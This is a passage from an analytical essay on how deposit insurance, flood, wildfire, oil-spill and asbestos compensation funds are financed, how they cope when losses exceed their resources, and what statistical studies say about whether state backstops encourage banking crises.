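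The FDIC has aimed for a 2% reserve ratio ever since but has not reached it. The ratio was 1.36% in June 2025, when the fund held $145.3 billion, according to RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025). By mid-2026 the ratio had risen to 1.48%, according to an FDIC statement republished by Compliance Alliance, an adviser to banks.

### Deposits that nobody had insured

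US deposit insurance covers each depositor for up to $250,000 at any one bank. Most of the money deposited at Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, was above that limit. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and in March 2023 its customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. Regulators closed it on 10 March and Signature Bank, in New York, two days later.

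That weekend, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would protect every deposit at both banks. They used an emergency clause that lets them go beyond the insurance limit if they think the usual treatment would endanger the financial system. The law allowed this but did not require it, so depositors had no prior right to protection above $250,000, only an implicit guarantee.

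The FDIC estimated the extra cost at about $16 billion. The emergency clause requires it to recover such losses through a special levy, so taxpayers did not pay. The levy fell mainly on larger banks with many uninsured deposits. But a company with $50 million in the bank now has less reason to check whether the bank is sound, although it can't be certain that officials would make the same decision again.

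The decision also makes the fund look smaller. The FDIC measures its fund against insured deposits. Shah's *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady* puts banks' total deposits at $20.9 trillion in September 2026, nearly twice the insured amount, so a fund equal to 1.48% of insured deposits is only about 0.8% of total deposits.

Shah also reports that banks had $486 billion of unrealised losses on bonds and other securities, about three times what the fund holds. A bank realises these losses only if it has to sell the securities early, and its shareholders' capital absorbs them first. But the losses are highly correlated across banks, because a rise in interest rates lowers the value of nearly every bank's bonds.

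### Flood insurance on credit

The National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) is a federal insurer and the main source of flood cover for American homes. Its 4.6 million policies provide $1.3 trillion in cover, according to Orrick's *Congressional Research Service details potential impacts of National Flood Insurance Program lapse* (2025).

Congress did not design the National Flood Insurance Program to hold enough money for extreme floods. The 1968 law lets the programme borrow from the Treasury, and current and future policyholders are responsible for repaying the debt (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For decades, the programme took out small loans and repaid them with interest.

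The US National Flood Insurance Program borrowed about $17 billion after Hurricane Katrina and the other storms of 2005, and about $6 billion more after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the programme reached its legal borrowing limit of $30.4 billion with claims still to pay (Insurance Journal, 2017). That October, Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt, the first time it had cancelled any, and two weeks later the programme borrowed another $6.1 billion.

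By cancelling $16 billion of the programme's debt, Congress made taxpayers pay for past floods. Raising the borrowing limit instead would have let the programme pay the same claims just as quickly, while leaving policyholders formally responsible for the debt.

The programme borrowed another $2 billion in February 2025. This raised its debt to $22.5 billion and left it able to borrow $7.9 billion more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*. Insured losses equal to just 2% of its total cover would be $26 billion.

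Policyholders have mostly been paying interest. Before the 2025 loan, the Congressional Research Service put their payments since 2005 at $6.17 billion in interest and $2.82 billion in principal. Assuming 3% interest, paying off the present debt over 20 years would take about $1.5 billion a year, or $330 per policy, on top of the cost of new floods. If the programme charged that much, some owners of safer houses would drop their cover, and each remaining policyholder would owe more.

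Premiums were too low even without the debt. According to EESI, an environmental policy institute, GAO considers the programme financially unsound because its premiums do not reflect each property's flood risk. The programme began to price policies by individual risk in 2021, but the law limits most increases to 18% a year. At that rate, a household paying half the premium its risk warrants needs five annual increases to catch up. The programme now also buys reinsurance and issues catastrophe bonds, which reduce its need to borrow but don't raise money to repay its debt.

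Most of the programme's credit line depends on Congress renewing the programme, which it has done for short periods 33 times since late 2017. If a renewal failed, the borrowing limit would drop from over $30 billion to $1 billion, according to Orrick. Existing policies would remain valid, but the programme would already owe more than 20 times its new limit.

### California's wildfire fund

In California, an electricity company generally has to pay for the damage if its equipment starts a fire, even if it was not negligent. Fires in 2017 and 2018 drove the state's largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, into bankruptcy, and it settled the claims for about $25.5 billion. In response, the legislature created a Wildfire Fund in 2019 for the state's three large investor-owned electricity companies. The fund was set at $21 billion, less than Pacific Gas and Electric's settlements. The California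 Earthquake Authority, which already ran the state's earthquake pool, administers it.

The companies' shareholders contribute half of the money, and customers contribute the other half through a charge on their bills until 2035. The $21 billion therefore includes money the fund has not yet collected. A company pays roughly the first $1 billion of its wildfire claims in a year from its own insurance or assets, and the fund pays claims above that amount. If regulators later decide the company acted unreasonably, it has to repay the fund, up to a cap that depends on the size of its business.

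On 7 January 2025 a fire started near Southern California Edison's power lines in Eaton Canyon and burned through Altadena, outside Los Angeles. It killed at least 17 people and destroyed about 9,400 buildings, according to E&E News' *Southern California Edison to tap state wildfire fund for Eaton Fire costs* (2025). Edison has not admitted fault. The administrator of the California Wildfire Fund decided in September 2025 that Edison qualified for payments. The fund acknowledged in its annual report that the claims could use up all of its money if Edison turned out to be liable (California Wildfire Fund, 2025).

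State documents put insured losses from the Eaton Fire at up to $15.2 billion, according to *Insured Eaton Fire Claims Could Exhaust California’s $21 Billion Wildfire Fund*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. That figure excludes uninsured losses, injuries and deaths. California's wildfire fund is also responsible for claims from two earlier fires.

Much of the money may go to insurance companies, because an insurer that has paid a homeowner can usually recover the payment from whoever caused the fire. Under the 2019 law, the fund's administrator must approve most settlements with insurers at 40% of the claim or less. At 40%, the insurers would receive about $6 billion instead of $15.2 billion, so the fund's survival depends heavily on these negotiations. The council that oversees the fund has considered rules that would put homeowners and renters first. Edison has set up its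 own programme to pay victims who would rather settle than sue.

In September 2025, the legislature responded to the fire by passing SB 254, which created a separate account with about $18 billion of capacity. The money again comes from companies and customers, and the law authorised up to $10 billion of bonds to make some of it available sooner. The account covers only fires that start after 19 September 2025, so it excludes the Eaton fire. If the old fund runs out, Edison will owe the remaining claims.

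The new account is probably too small as well. The Earthquake Authority told the legislature in 2026 that a fund with a 75% chance of lasting 20 years would need about $36 billion, according to Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026). Even that fund would have the equivalent of a 1.4% chance of failing each year, nearly three times what European law allows an insurer.

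In August 2026, the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund, was still dealing with claims from all three fires, and its staff were still planning how to run the new account.

So far, general taxpayers have hardly been involved. But customers cannot avoid the wildfire charge by switching electricity suppliers, so for most households it works much like a tax. The legislature has now used the charge twice in six years, which has kept the companies solvent without an explicit guarantee from the state budget.

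### Spain's Consorcio

Spain's Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros paid promptly for its worst disaster. It is a state-owned insurer that covers floods, earthquakes, terrorism and some other catastrophes. Anyone who buys an ordinary private policy on a home, business or vehicle pays it a compulsory surcharge and automatically receives its cover. The Consorcio keeps the surplus from quiet years, which had grown to several billion euros by 2024, and the Spanish state guarantees its obligations if that money runs out.

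The floods of 29 October 2024 around Valencia caused the largest loss in the Consorcio's 71-year history, according to its director general, Rodríguez-Ponga Salamanca. It had paid over €2.6 billion by March 2025 and over €4 billion by November, according to *The 2024 Valencia Floods* (Villamayor Pozo, 2025). By 24 August 2026 it had dealt with 99.6% of 251,696 claims and paid €4.58 billion, an average of about €18,000 per claim, according to figures from La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish prime minister's office.

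Rodríguez-Ponga Salamanca and Villamayor Pozo work for the Consorcio, so they have reason to present its record favourably. But the government's running totals support their account of the scale and speed of payment.

The Consorcio has a broad base of contributors. After a flood in Valencia, flat owners in Madrid and drivers in Galicia are unharmed and keep paying the surcharge. The American flood programme depends much more on people who live near water, many of whom buy cover only because their mortgage lender requires it.

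The surcharge on a home does not depend on whether it stands on a flood plain. A fund can stay solvent without risk-based premiums if its total income matches its total losses and members who pay more than their risk warrants cannot leave. However, the surcharge gives people no reason to build somewhere safer.

Spanish taxpayers also paid for losses that the Consorcio did not insure. The government's figures include €1.75 billion to repair municipal infrastructure and €348 million in aid to businesses and the self-employed. The floods also do not show how the Consorcio would manage a disaster several times as large, when it might have to call on the state guarantee.

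### What turns a loan into a bailout

A government that lends to a fund usually says that the industry will repay the loan. Repayment depends on how many contributors survive, whether the fund can make them pay, and how far its premiums fall short of its losses.

| Fund | Contributors after the loss | Power to charge them | Premiums compared with losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSLIC, 1980s | Many insolvent, and the rest too weak | Yes, but little left to collect | Far too low | Taxpayers paid 81% |
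| FDIC, 2009 | Weakened, but with ample capital | Yes, without a new law | Too low before the crisis, higher after it | Banks refilled the fund |
| US flood programme | Able to pay, but many can leave | Limited by Congress | Too low | $16 billion cancelled, $22.5 billion still owed |
| California Wildfire Fund | Three companies and their captive customers | New law needed for more money | Probably too low | Companies and customers pay so far |
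| Spanish Consorcio | Nearly all unaffected | Yes | Roughly equal so far | Paid from reserves |

A fund's power to levy its members helps only if they have money to pay. FSLIC could charge its members, but the same rise in interest rates had harmed almost all of them. The other Japanese nuclear operators could pay for Fukushima because they had other income.

Policyholders in the American flood programme could probably afford higher premiums, but Congress limits the increases, and without those limits many would leave. When Congress cancelled some of the programme's debt in 2017, it therefore recognised part of a loss that taxpayers had arguably been bearing already.

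Premiums close to the actual risk build a larger fund before a disaster and make it possible to repay loans afterwards. A fund whose ordinary income only just covers ordinary claims has nothing left to repay old debts. The flood programme repaid its loans when they were small, but after 2005 its debt was too large to repay from premiums that did not cover the risk.

The purpose of a loan can also affect how easily a fund repays it. In the early 1990s, when many banks were failing, the FDIC borrowed working capital from the Treasury to pay depositors while it waited to sell the failed banks' assets. The debt peaked at $15 billion in June 1992, and the FDIC had repaid all of it by August 1993, partly with money from selling the banks' loans and buildings.

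An accident fund has no such assets to sell, so almost all repayment would have to come from later levies. The FDIC's record of repaying the Treasury is therefore encouraging for short-term loans to a bank insurer, but it is weaker evidence on whether an industry could repay the cost of a catastrophe.

Researchers and journalists also pay much more attention to funds that fail than to funds that stay solvent. The savings and loan crisis led to many books and a national commission, while the FDIC's history of the 2008 crisis mentions the $15 billion loan and its repayment mainly in a footnote. The well-known cases in this section therefore probably exaggerate how often funds need rescuing. Counting every solvent fund as a success would be just as misleading, because many have never had to pay for a large disaster.

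## Oil spill and asbestos funds that pay only up to a limit

When the funds for bank failures, floods and wildfires ran short, someone usually found more money for the victims. The international funds for oil tanker spills, however, stop paying at a treaty limit, and the trusts for American asbestos victims have little beyond what bankrupt companies left them. If valid claims exceed the available money, both pay pro rata, giving every claimant the same percentage of a valid claim.

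### How the tanker funds work

The treaties make a tanker's owner strictly liable for oil pollution and require the owner to carry insurance. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. In return, the owner's liability is capped at an amount that depends on the ship's size. The owner loses the cap only by causing the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result.

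The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds, an intergovernmental organisation in London, provide two further layers of compensation. The table gives the limits from the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), at the March 2025 exchange rate.

| Total claims from one spill | Payer | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Up to between $6 million and $119 million, depending on the ship | The shipowner's insurer | 145 |
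| From there to $270 million | The 1992 Fund | 122 |
| $270 million to $997 million | The Supplementary Fund | 33 |

The 1992 Fund charges companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. More than 420 companies contribute, according to IOPC Funds (2023). The fund keeps a small general reserve that covers roughly the first $5 million of its payments for a spill. For larger payments, it opens a separate account and bills the companies as it expects to need the money, so most of its capacity comes from levies charged after a spill.

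The levy is unusually dependable because a spill off one coast does not stop other countries from importing oil. It is also small. The 1992 Fund's 2024 levy included £30 million for the *Marine Honour* spill, or about 2 pence per tonne. In November 2025 the Fund decided to collect another £5 million for the *Princess Empress*, a tanker that sank in the Philippines, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025).

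Governments do not guarantee the 1992 Fund, and a state owes its companies' contributions only if it volunteers to pay them. As of April 2025, the Supplementary Fund had never had to pay for a spill.

### The *Prestige*

On 13 November 2002 the tanker *Prestige* began leaking heavy fuel oil off Galicia, in north-western Spain. Six days later it broke in two and sank while being towed away from the coast. It spilled about 63,000 tonnes of oil, which polluted the Spanish and French coasts and forced fisheries to close.

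The liability of the *Prestige*'s owner was capped at €22.8 million, and the 1992 Fund could bring the total to €171.5 million. Governments had agreed in October 2000 to raise the limits by half, but the increase took effect only in November 2003, as the Fuels Industry Association of South Africa notes. At the exchange rate used for the *Prestige*, the higher limit would have provided about €258 million.

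In May 2003 the 1992 Fund estimated that damage from the Prestige oil spill could reach €1 billion and decided to pay 15% of each assessed loss for the time being. Paying early claimants more might have left nothing for later ones. France's environment minister condemned the decision on television as premature, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Prestige payments limited*.

The insurer, the London P&I Club, is an industry mutual. It deposited the shipowner's €22.8 million with a Spanish court instead of paying victims directly, because its lawyers warned that the court might ignore direct payments and make the club pay twice.

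#### What Spain and France did

Spain had no treaty obligation to cover the shortfall, but in June 2003 it set aside €160 million to compensate victims in full, and a year later raised this to €249.5 million. Under the terms described in IOPC Funds' *Incidents involving the 1992 Fund* (2005), claimants gave up their other claims over the spill and transferred their rights to the state, which could then claim from the 1992 Fund itself. By May 2005 about 19,500 fishery workers had accepted, for a total of €88 million, or roughly €4,500 each. Spain and its regions also paid €40 a day to people put out of work by the fishing bans.

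The government therefore took over most of the victims' risk. By 2016 it had claimed €984.8 million from the 1992 Fund, whose experts accepted only €300.2 million (IOPC Funds, 2016). The experts considered the clean-up out of proportion to the pollution and found that some payments to the fishing industry were aid paid without regard to each recipient's losses.

The 1992 Fund's director wanted to pay private claimants more without risking an overpayment. In 2005 he estimated that valid claims would total €573 million, and €171.5 million is 30% of that. He proposed paying 30% if the governments protected the 1992 Fund in case the estimate was too low. Spain supplied a bank guarantee and promised to compensate all claimants in Spain. France agreed that its own claim, later assessed at €42.2 million, would be paid only after every other French claimant's. Portugal declined to give a guarantee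 and stayed at 15%. The 30% rate began in April 2006.

According to the British delegation in IOPC Funds' *Revision of maximum amount of compensation available under the 1992 Conventions* (2000), governments had already helped in this way after the *Nakhodka* and *Erika* spills of the 1990s. States, insurers and, for the *Erika*, private companies had advanced money to claimants in financial difficulty. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fund agrees to pay 100% of Erika claims* reports that the 1992 Fund later raised the payment rate for *Erika* claims from 80% to 100%, once it was sure enough of their total.

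#### How the litigation ended

A Spanish criminal court acquitted the captain in 2013 and awarded no compensation. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted him of a crime against the environment. It also found that the shipowner had been reckless and so could not rely on its liability cap, and it held the insurer liable up to the policy's limit of $1 billion. The 1992 Fund's director called the ruling against the insurer a clear breach of the treaty, which lets an insurer keep the cap even when the owner loses it.

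In December 2018 the court put the damage at €1,439 million, of which €885 million was for pollution losses. The other €554 million was for moral damage and harm to the environment itself, which the 1992 Fund does not cover. IOPC Funds (2022) give the final rate as 15.22%, although dividing €171.5 million by €885 million gives about 19%. By September 2022, almost 20 years after the spill, the Spanish court had paid out €51.7 million of the money deposited with it.

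Spain and France also tried to collect €855 million from the insurer in England. The policy required arbitration in London and contained a "pay to be paid" clause, under which the insurer owed third parties nothing until the shipowner had paid them. A shipowner whose main asset has sunk is unlikely to do that. English courts refused to enforce the Spanish judgment, and Spain's last attempt to appeal failed in May 2025, according to the UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Spain (Appellant) v The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance*.

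On 28 October 2026 the UK Supreme Court backed the *Prestige* insurer's claim for damages from Spain and France for suing it in Spain instead of going to arbitration (Croucher, 2026, *Insurer Revives Damages Bid In Oil Spill Fight At Top Court*). Accounts differ on how much the countries owe. Blueconomy's *Prestige, la Corte Suprema dà ragione all’assicuratore* (2026) reports that the sums set by the arbitrators stand, while Infobae's *El Supremo del Reino Unido reconoce a la aseguradora del 'Prestige'* (2026) reports that the judgment sets no amount. Taxpayers in both countries may therefore have to pay the insurer as well as bear most of the cost of the damage.

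### *Deepwater Horizon*

The tanker treaties do not cover drilling rigs, and the United States has its own system. On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the *Deepwater Horizon* rig off Louisiana and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

American law made BP, which operated the well, pay all clean-up costs, but it capped BP's liability for other damages, such as lost fishing income, at $75 million. Beyond that, victims could turn to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, a federal pool financed mainly by an 8-cent tax on each barrel of oil. The fund could spend at most $1 billion on one spill. If victims had lost $20 billion and both limits had held, they would have received about 5% of their losses, even if the fund had spent nothing on the clean-up.

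The federal pool's $1 billion limit applied to its total spending on a spill, so money it spent on the emergency response still counted towards the limit after BP had repaid it. GAO suggested that Congress count only spending that the responsible company had not repaid.

In June 2010, after a meeting with President Obama, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a trust over three and a half years, with some of its American assets as security. That was more than 250 times its liability cap for damages and 20 times what the federal pool could spend. BP also promised to pay legitimate claims above the cap, and the government made clear that the $20 billion was not an upper limit. The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg took over the claims that August as an independent administrator and had paid about $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses by early 2012. By 2018 BP put the total cost of the disaster,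 including the clean-up and penalties, at about $65 billion.

BP could pay because it had made a profit of about $17 billion in 2009 and had roughly $100 billion of net assets. It suspended its dividend and sold oilfields to raise cash.

BP also had strong reasons to pay. The cap did not apply if BP had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule, and in 2014 a federal judge found that it had been grossly negligent. State laws could impose liability beyond the federal cap. BP faced criminal charges and pollution penalties of up to $4,300 a barrel, or up to $13.7 billion for the 3.19 million barrels the court estimated had spilled. The government controlled permits for BP's other wells in the Gulf.

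If a judgment-proof company had drilled the same well, victims would have depended on the federal pool and on whatever Congress chose to add.

Even with a rich defendant, not everyone recovered their full losses. Feinberg offered recipients of emergency payments a quick final payment of $5,000 for individuals or $25,000 for businesses if they gave up the right to sue. Many accepted, and some may have lost more than that.

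### The Manville asbestos trust

Johns Manville was once the largest American producer of asbestos, an insulating mineral fibre that causes lung disease and cancer. The company was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982, but it faced thousands of lawsuits and expected many more. Its reorganisation created a trust in 1988 to pay all present and future victims.

The trust started with assets worth about $2.5 billion, but much of that was bonds and shares issued by Manville. By December 1992 the trust owned 80% of the company, according to a talk to former employees published by JM Retirees (1993). The victims' compensation therefore depended on the profits of the company that had injured them, much as Japan's recovery of its Fukushima money depends on TEPCO.

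The trust's planners had expected at most about 100,000 claims over its life, but it received more than that in roughly its first two years. It paid over 20,000 of them, at an average of about $42,000, and soon nearly ran out of cash. In 1990 a federal judge halted most payments, and litigation over a new plan then lasted several years.

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that in July 1994 the trust's chairman, Robert Falise, called pro rata payment "unfortunately necessary" and hoped to raise the percentage once the number of future claims was clearer. The trust began paying 10% of each claim's value in 1995. It cut the rate to 5% in 2001, raised it to 7.5% in 2008, and had reduced it to 5.1% by the early 2020s. The trust values a typical claim for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, at $350,000, so at 5.1% the victim receives $17,850.

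Nearly 100 companies have filed for bankruptcy partly because of asbestos claims, according to Bates White, a consultancy, and most of them set up similar trusts. These trusts commonly pay only a small percentage of a claim's value. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust (2023) cut its rate from 8% to 7%. *ACandS Asbestos Settlement Trust Lowers Payout* reports a cut from 4.0% to 3.2% in September 2024. Some claimants who had already returned their papers kept the old rate, while the rest received a fifth less.

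### Early claimants against later ones

Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person breathes in asbestos fibres. A trust therefore has to choose its payment percentage decades before it knows how many people will claim.

Suppose a trust has $2 billion, earns nothing on its investments, and pays its first $1 billion of claims in full. If another $19 billion of claims then arrives, the later victims share the remaining $1 billion and get about 5 cents on the dollar. If the trustees had known the total from the start, they could have paid everyone 10 cents on the dollar. Manville's early claimants similarly received 10 to 20 times the share that later ones did.

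A trust that is too cautious also harms claimants by paying them too little at first. Most people with mesothelioma die within two years of diagnosis, so any further payment often goes to their heirs.

Early claimants have lawyers and want trusts to pay a high percentage of each claim, but many later claimants don't yet know they are ill. American bankruptcy law therefore requires a representative for future victims and requires trusts to treat similar present and future claims in much the same way. Celotex's trustee consulted such a representative before the 2023 cut.

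A trust can also attract claims by making them easier to file. Biggs (2003), an actuary testifying to the US Senate about a proposed national asbestos trust, had raised her firm's forecast of future mesothelioma claims to about 41,000. She expected more victims to come forward because of publicity and because they could claim with free legal help instead of suing. The extra claims would come from genuine victims of a fatal disease, so the trust would compensate more of the people it was meant to help, but it would also need more money.

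Oil spills usually cause financial losses that appear within a few years, so a fund can soon estimate the total. The 1992 Fund raised its *Prestige* payment rate from 15% to 30% after about three years, while the Manville trust was still changing its payment rate decades after it opened.

### What victims received

| Victims | Share of valid claim | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Prestige*: fishery workers in Spain's scheme | Full, on the state's assessment | Mostly within two and a half years |
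| *Prestige*: private claimants in France | 15%, then 30% | Several years for many |
| *Prestige*: claimants in the Spanish court case | 15.22% from the 1992 Fund and the shipowner's deposit | About 17 years or more for final payments |
| *Deepwater Horizon*: people and businesses | No pro rata cut, but some accepted fixed sums | Weeks for first payments, years for disputed claims |
| Manville: claimants paid before the 1990 halt | Full settlement value | Up to about eight years for those who had sued before the bankruptcy |
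| Manville: claimants since 1995 | 5% to 10% | At least 13 years for those who had sued before the bankruptcy |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. Each fund decides what counts as a valid claim, and Spain's government claimed more than three times what the 1992 Fund's experts would accept. A Manville victim may also collect from several other companies' trusts. Still, the victims who did best had either a government willing to pay or a rich defendant.

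### Does a firm limit make anyone more careful?

A fund that never pays more than its limit should discourage carelessness among people who expect to bear the losses above it, but only if they can help prevent those losses. The Galician fishermen bore the excess until Spain stepped in, and they had no way to make a tanker safer.

The owner of the *Prestige* could have made the ship safer, but limiting what the fund pays does not increase what the owner pays. The owner's liability was capped at €22.8 million, under 3% of the pollution damage, so it gave the owner little reason to pay for repairs, as with any company whose cap is far below the harm it can cause.

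Companies can choose which ships carry their oil, and two large oil companies had rejected the *Prestige* after checking it. But the levy gives them little reason to check, because a company pays the same amount per tonne regardless of the condition of the tanker that delivers its oil.

A coastal state that expects to pay for damage above the limit has a reason to inspect ships and ban dangerous designs. The *Prestige* spill helped speed up the European ban on single-hulled tankers, according to Blueconomy. A limit also discourages states from overspending on clean-ups at other people's expense, but the 1992 Fund can already refuse unreasonable costs, so it can prevent this without underpaying fishermen.

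Asbestos shows another weakness of the argument. Most exposure happened long before 1988, so a low payment could not make anyone handle the material more carefully. It could at most serve as a warning to companies now using other substances that cause harm slowly, but a company that discounts the future at 5% a year would pay only about $14 today to avoid a $100 payment in 40 years.

The better argument for limits is that they make strict liability and insurance acceptable to industry. ICS, the shipowners' international association, calls the limits "the essential quid pro quo" for strict liability. If courts can ignore them, insurers may charge more or fight claims for longer. According to IUMI (2017), the marine insurers' association, member states of the IOPC Funds agreed at a 2017 meeting that uncertainty about the limits could delay payments, although Spain dissented from the plan to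 look for remedies.

This argument justifies having a limit, but not any particular amount. At the exchange rate used for the *Prestige*, today's Supplementary Fund could have raised total compensation to about €953 million, enough to cover all €885 million of pollution losses. Spreading that cost over hundreds of oil companies would probably not have threatened any of them.

Inflation also reduces the real value of a fixed limit. Congress set the American damages cap for offshore wells at $75 million in 1990, and the cap was still $75 million in 2010, although prices had risen by about two-thirds. The 1992 Fund's limit has not changed since 2003.

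## What statistical studies say about state backstops

The history of a single fund can show who paid after a disaster, but not whether people would have taken more care if they had not expected help. Nobody can observe the same fund both with and without a backstop. Statistical studies try to get around this by comparing many countries, companies or households, some with a backstop and some without.

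Most of these studies concern banks, because there are many deposit insurance schemes to compare. *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline* (Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt, 2024) reports that about 20 countries had an explicit scheme in 1980 and more than 100 had one by 2016.

### Deposit insurance and banking crises

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, used data from 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 to estimate how a country's chance of a banking crisis in a given year depended on its economy, institutions and deposit insurance. They defined a crisis as starting when bad loans passed 10% of banks' assets, when a rescue cost more than 2% of national income, or when the government took emergency steps such as freezing deposits or nationalising many banks.

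Crises were more likely in countries with explicit deposit insurance, particularly where the government did not control interest rates and institutions were weak. The amount of cover mattered a great deal. Countries that insured each depositor for four times GDP per person were five times as likely to have a crisis as countries that insured less than one times GDP per person. (The American limit of $250,000 is about three times.)

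But the whole sample contained only 40 crises, according to *Safety Net Design and Systemic Risk* (Klüh 2005). Dividing them among countries with different limits, funds and institutions leaves very few in each group, so reclassifying a handful could change the estimates a lot.

The study also found more trouble where the government ran the scheme and where the insurer held a large fund. The finding about large funds is a problem for supporters of prefunding, and Klüh offers two possible explanations for it. A visible fund can give depositors a false sense of safety, and banks that have already paid in may have less reason to watch one another than banks that expect a levy.

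However, a fund makes it easier for officials to close a weak bank, because they do not first have to find the money. The American savings and loan insurer had too little money, and regulators let insolvent associations stay open for years. Countries that expect trouble may also build larger funds, which would produce the same correlation even if the funds did no harm.

*Deposit Insurance Around the Globe* (Kane and Demirguc-Kunt, 2001) reports that deposit insurance had no statistically significant effect in countries with strong institutions. Good supervisors may replace the scrutiny that insured depositors no longer provide. A simple comparison of countries with and without explicit insurance was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if insurance had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least that strong up to one time in ten.

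Barry Eichengreen and Carlos Arteta (2000) found that the result depended on the list of crises and the countries they used. Oddly, leaving out the rich countries weakened the result, although insurance should do the least harm there. Kane and Demirgüç-Kunt reply that the result is significant once the analysis includes the design of each scheme and the quality of each country's institutions. They may be right, but Demirgüç-Kunt also co-wrote the original study, and with so few crises, a researcher who tries enough design features will probably find some that seem to matter.

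The definition of a crisis creates another difficulty, because one test is whether the government spent 2% of national income on a rescue. A government that has promised to protect depositors is more likely to spend that much than one that lets them lose their money. The data may therefore include a banking collapse that taxpayers pay for but omit a similar one that depositors pay for, unless it meets another test.

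### When fragile countries choose insurance

A larger problem is that countries may adopt deposit insurance because their banks are already in danger. Suppose insurance halves the yearly risk of a banking crisis in any country that adopts it. Without insurance, each of 100 fragile countries has a 10% risk, and each of 100 stable countries has a 2% risk. Most of the fragile countries are worried enough to adopt insurance, and most of the stable ones are not.

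| Countries | With insurance | Without insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 80 countries, 5% risk | 20 countries, 10% risk |
| Stable | 20 countries, 1% risk | 80 countries, 2% risk |
| Average risk | 4.2% | 3.6% |

Insured countries have more crises, even though insurance has halved the risk in each of them. A researcher who ignored why countries adopt insurance would conclude that it causes crises.

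Real countries seem to behave somewhat like this. Of the 51 schemes in Klüh's sample, 27% began within three years after a systemic crisis, and another 13% within three years before one. South Korea passed its deposit insurance law in December 1995. Its deposit insurer later explained that financial liberalisation and fiercer competition had made failures more likely. A severe crisis followed in 1997, so in the data, Korea's deposit insurance appears to have led to the crisis.

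Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache tried to allow for this with an instrument, something that influences whether a country adopts insurance but is otherwise unrelated to its chance of a crisis. They used adoption by neighbouring countries, since governments tend to copy one another. But neighbours often liberalise their banks at about the same time and suffer the same shocks, so their adoption of insurance may be related to a country's chance of a crisis in other ways. Klüh is not sure that a valid instrument exists.

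He instead matched insured countries each year with uninsured countries that looked about equally likely to have insurance, based on factors including growth, inflation, income, financial liberalisation and the three largest banks' share of bank assets. Before matching, insured and uninsured countries had crises at the same rate. After matching, the crisis rate was about 10% a year in uninsured countries and about 5 percentage points lower in insured ones.

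This reverses the earlier finding, but it is weak evidence that insurance prevents crises. The size of the effect changed with the method, and only some of the estimates were statistically significant. Matching also cannot account for what officials knew but researchers could not measure, such as a supervisor's private worries about a large bank. Klüh does not conclude that countries should adopt insurance.

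The same problem affects research on emergency guarantees. According to Kane and Demirguc-Kunt, a study of 40 crises by Patrick Honohan and Daniela Klingebiel found that unlimited guarantees for depositors raised the cost to taxpayers without speeding up the recovery. But governments are most likely to issue unlimited guarantees in the worst crises, which would have been expensive even without them.

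Some of the disagreement may come from averaging good and bad years together. In a 2014 study, Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu found that generous deposit insurance was associated with riskier banks in normal years and safer banks during the global financial crisis. Over the whole period, the harm outweighed the benefit. The pattern makes sense if insurance encourages risky lending for years and then stops depositors from panicking when the loans go bad.

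It seems easier to show that guarantees lead banks to take risks than to show that those risks cause crises. Calomiris and Chen (2018), in *The Spread of Deposit Insurance*, found that more generous insurance had made banks' assets riskier since the 1970s. Their 2022 study again linked generous insurance to more lending but was inconclusive on whether crises became more frequent or severe, according to Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt.

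An explicit guarantee might even reduce risk-taking if it replaces a larger implicit one. Reint Gropp and Jukka Vesala found this pattern among 128 banks in 15 European countries, as Klüh recounts. Banks took less risk after their countries introduced explicit insurance, especially banks with a lot of subordinated debt, which is repaid only after deposits if a bank fails. Those lenders now had a clearer warning that the state would not protect them. The largest banks took as much risk as before, perhaps because everyone still expected the state to rescue them. Some of the countries had recently been through a crisis, which may be why their bankers became more cautious.

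### Banks before and after a rule change

Studies within a single country avoid some of these problems, because the banks share the same economy and the same laws. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt review several of them:

- After a lawsuit ended state guarantees for German savings banks in 2001, the banks cut off credit to their riskiest borrowers.
- After Bolivia introduced deposit insurance, its banks made riskier loans.
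- When the United States raised its insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 in 2008, the banks most affected by the change put more money into risky commercial property loans. Credit unions made more unsecured loans, and their loans then performed worse.

These results are more convincing than the cross-country ones on whether bankers respond to a guarantee, but they provide much less evidence of how many extra banks failed. Some studies of earlier American deposit insurance found no increase in failures.

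Guarantees also have less effect when people doubt them. In 1987, as it became clear that the American savings and loan insurer was insolvent, riskier associations had to pay higher interest even on fully insured deposits, according to Kane and Demirguc-Kunt. Depositors evidently thought Congress might not pay. They had reason to worry, because all eight of the deposit guarantee funds that American states set up between 1908 and 1917 failed in the 1920s, and depositors avoided losses only in Texas.

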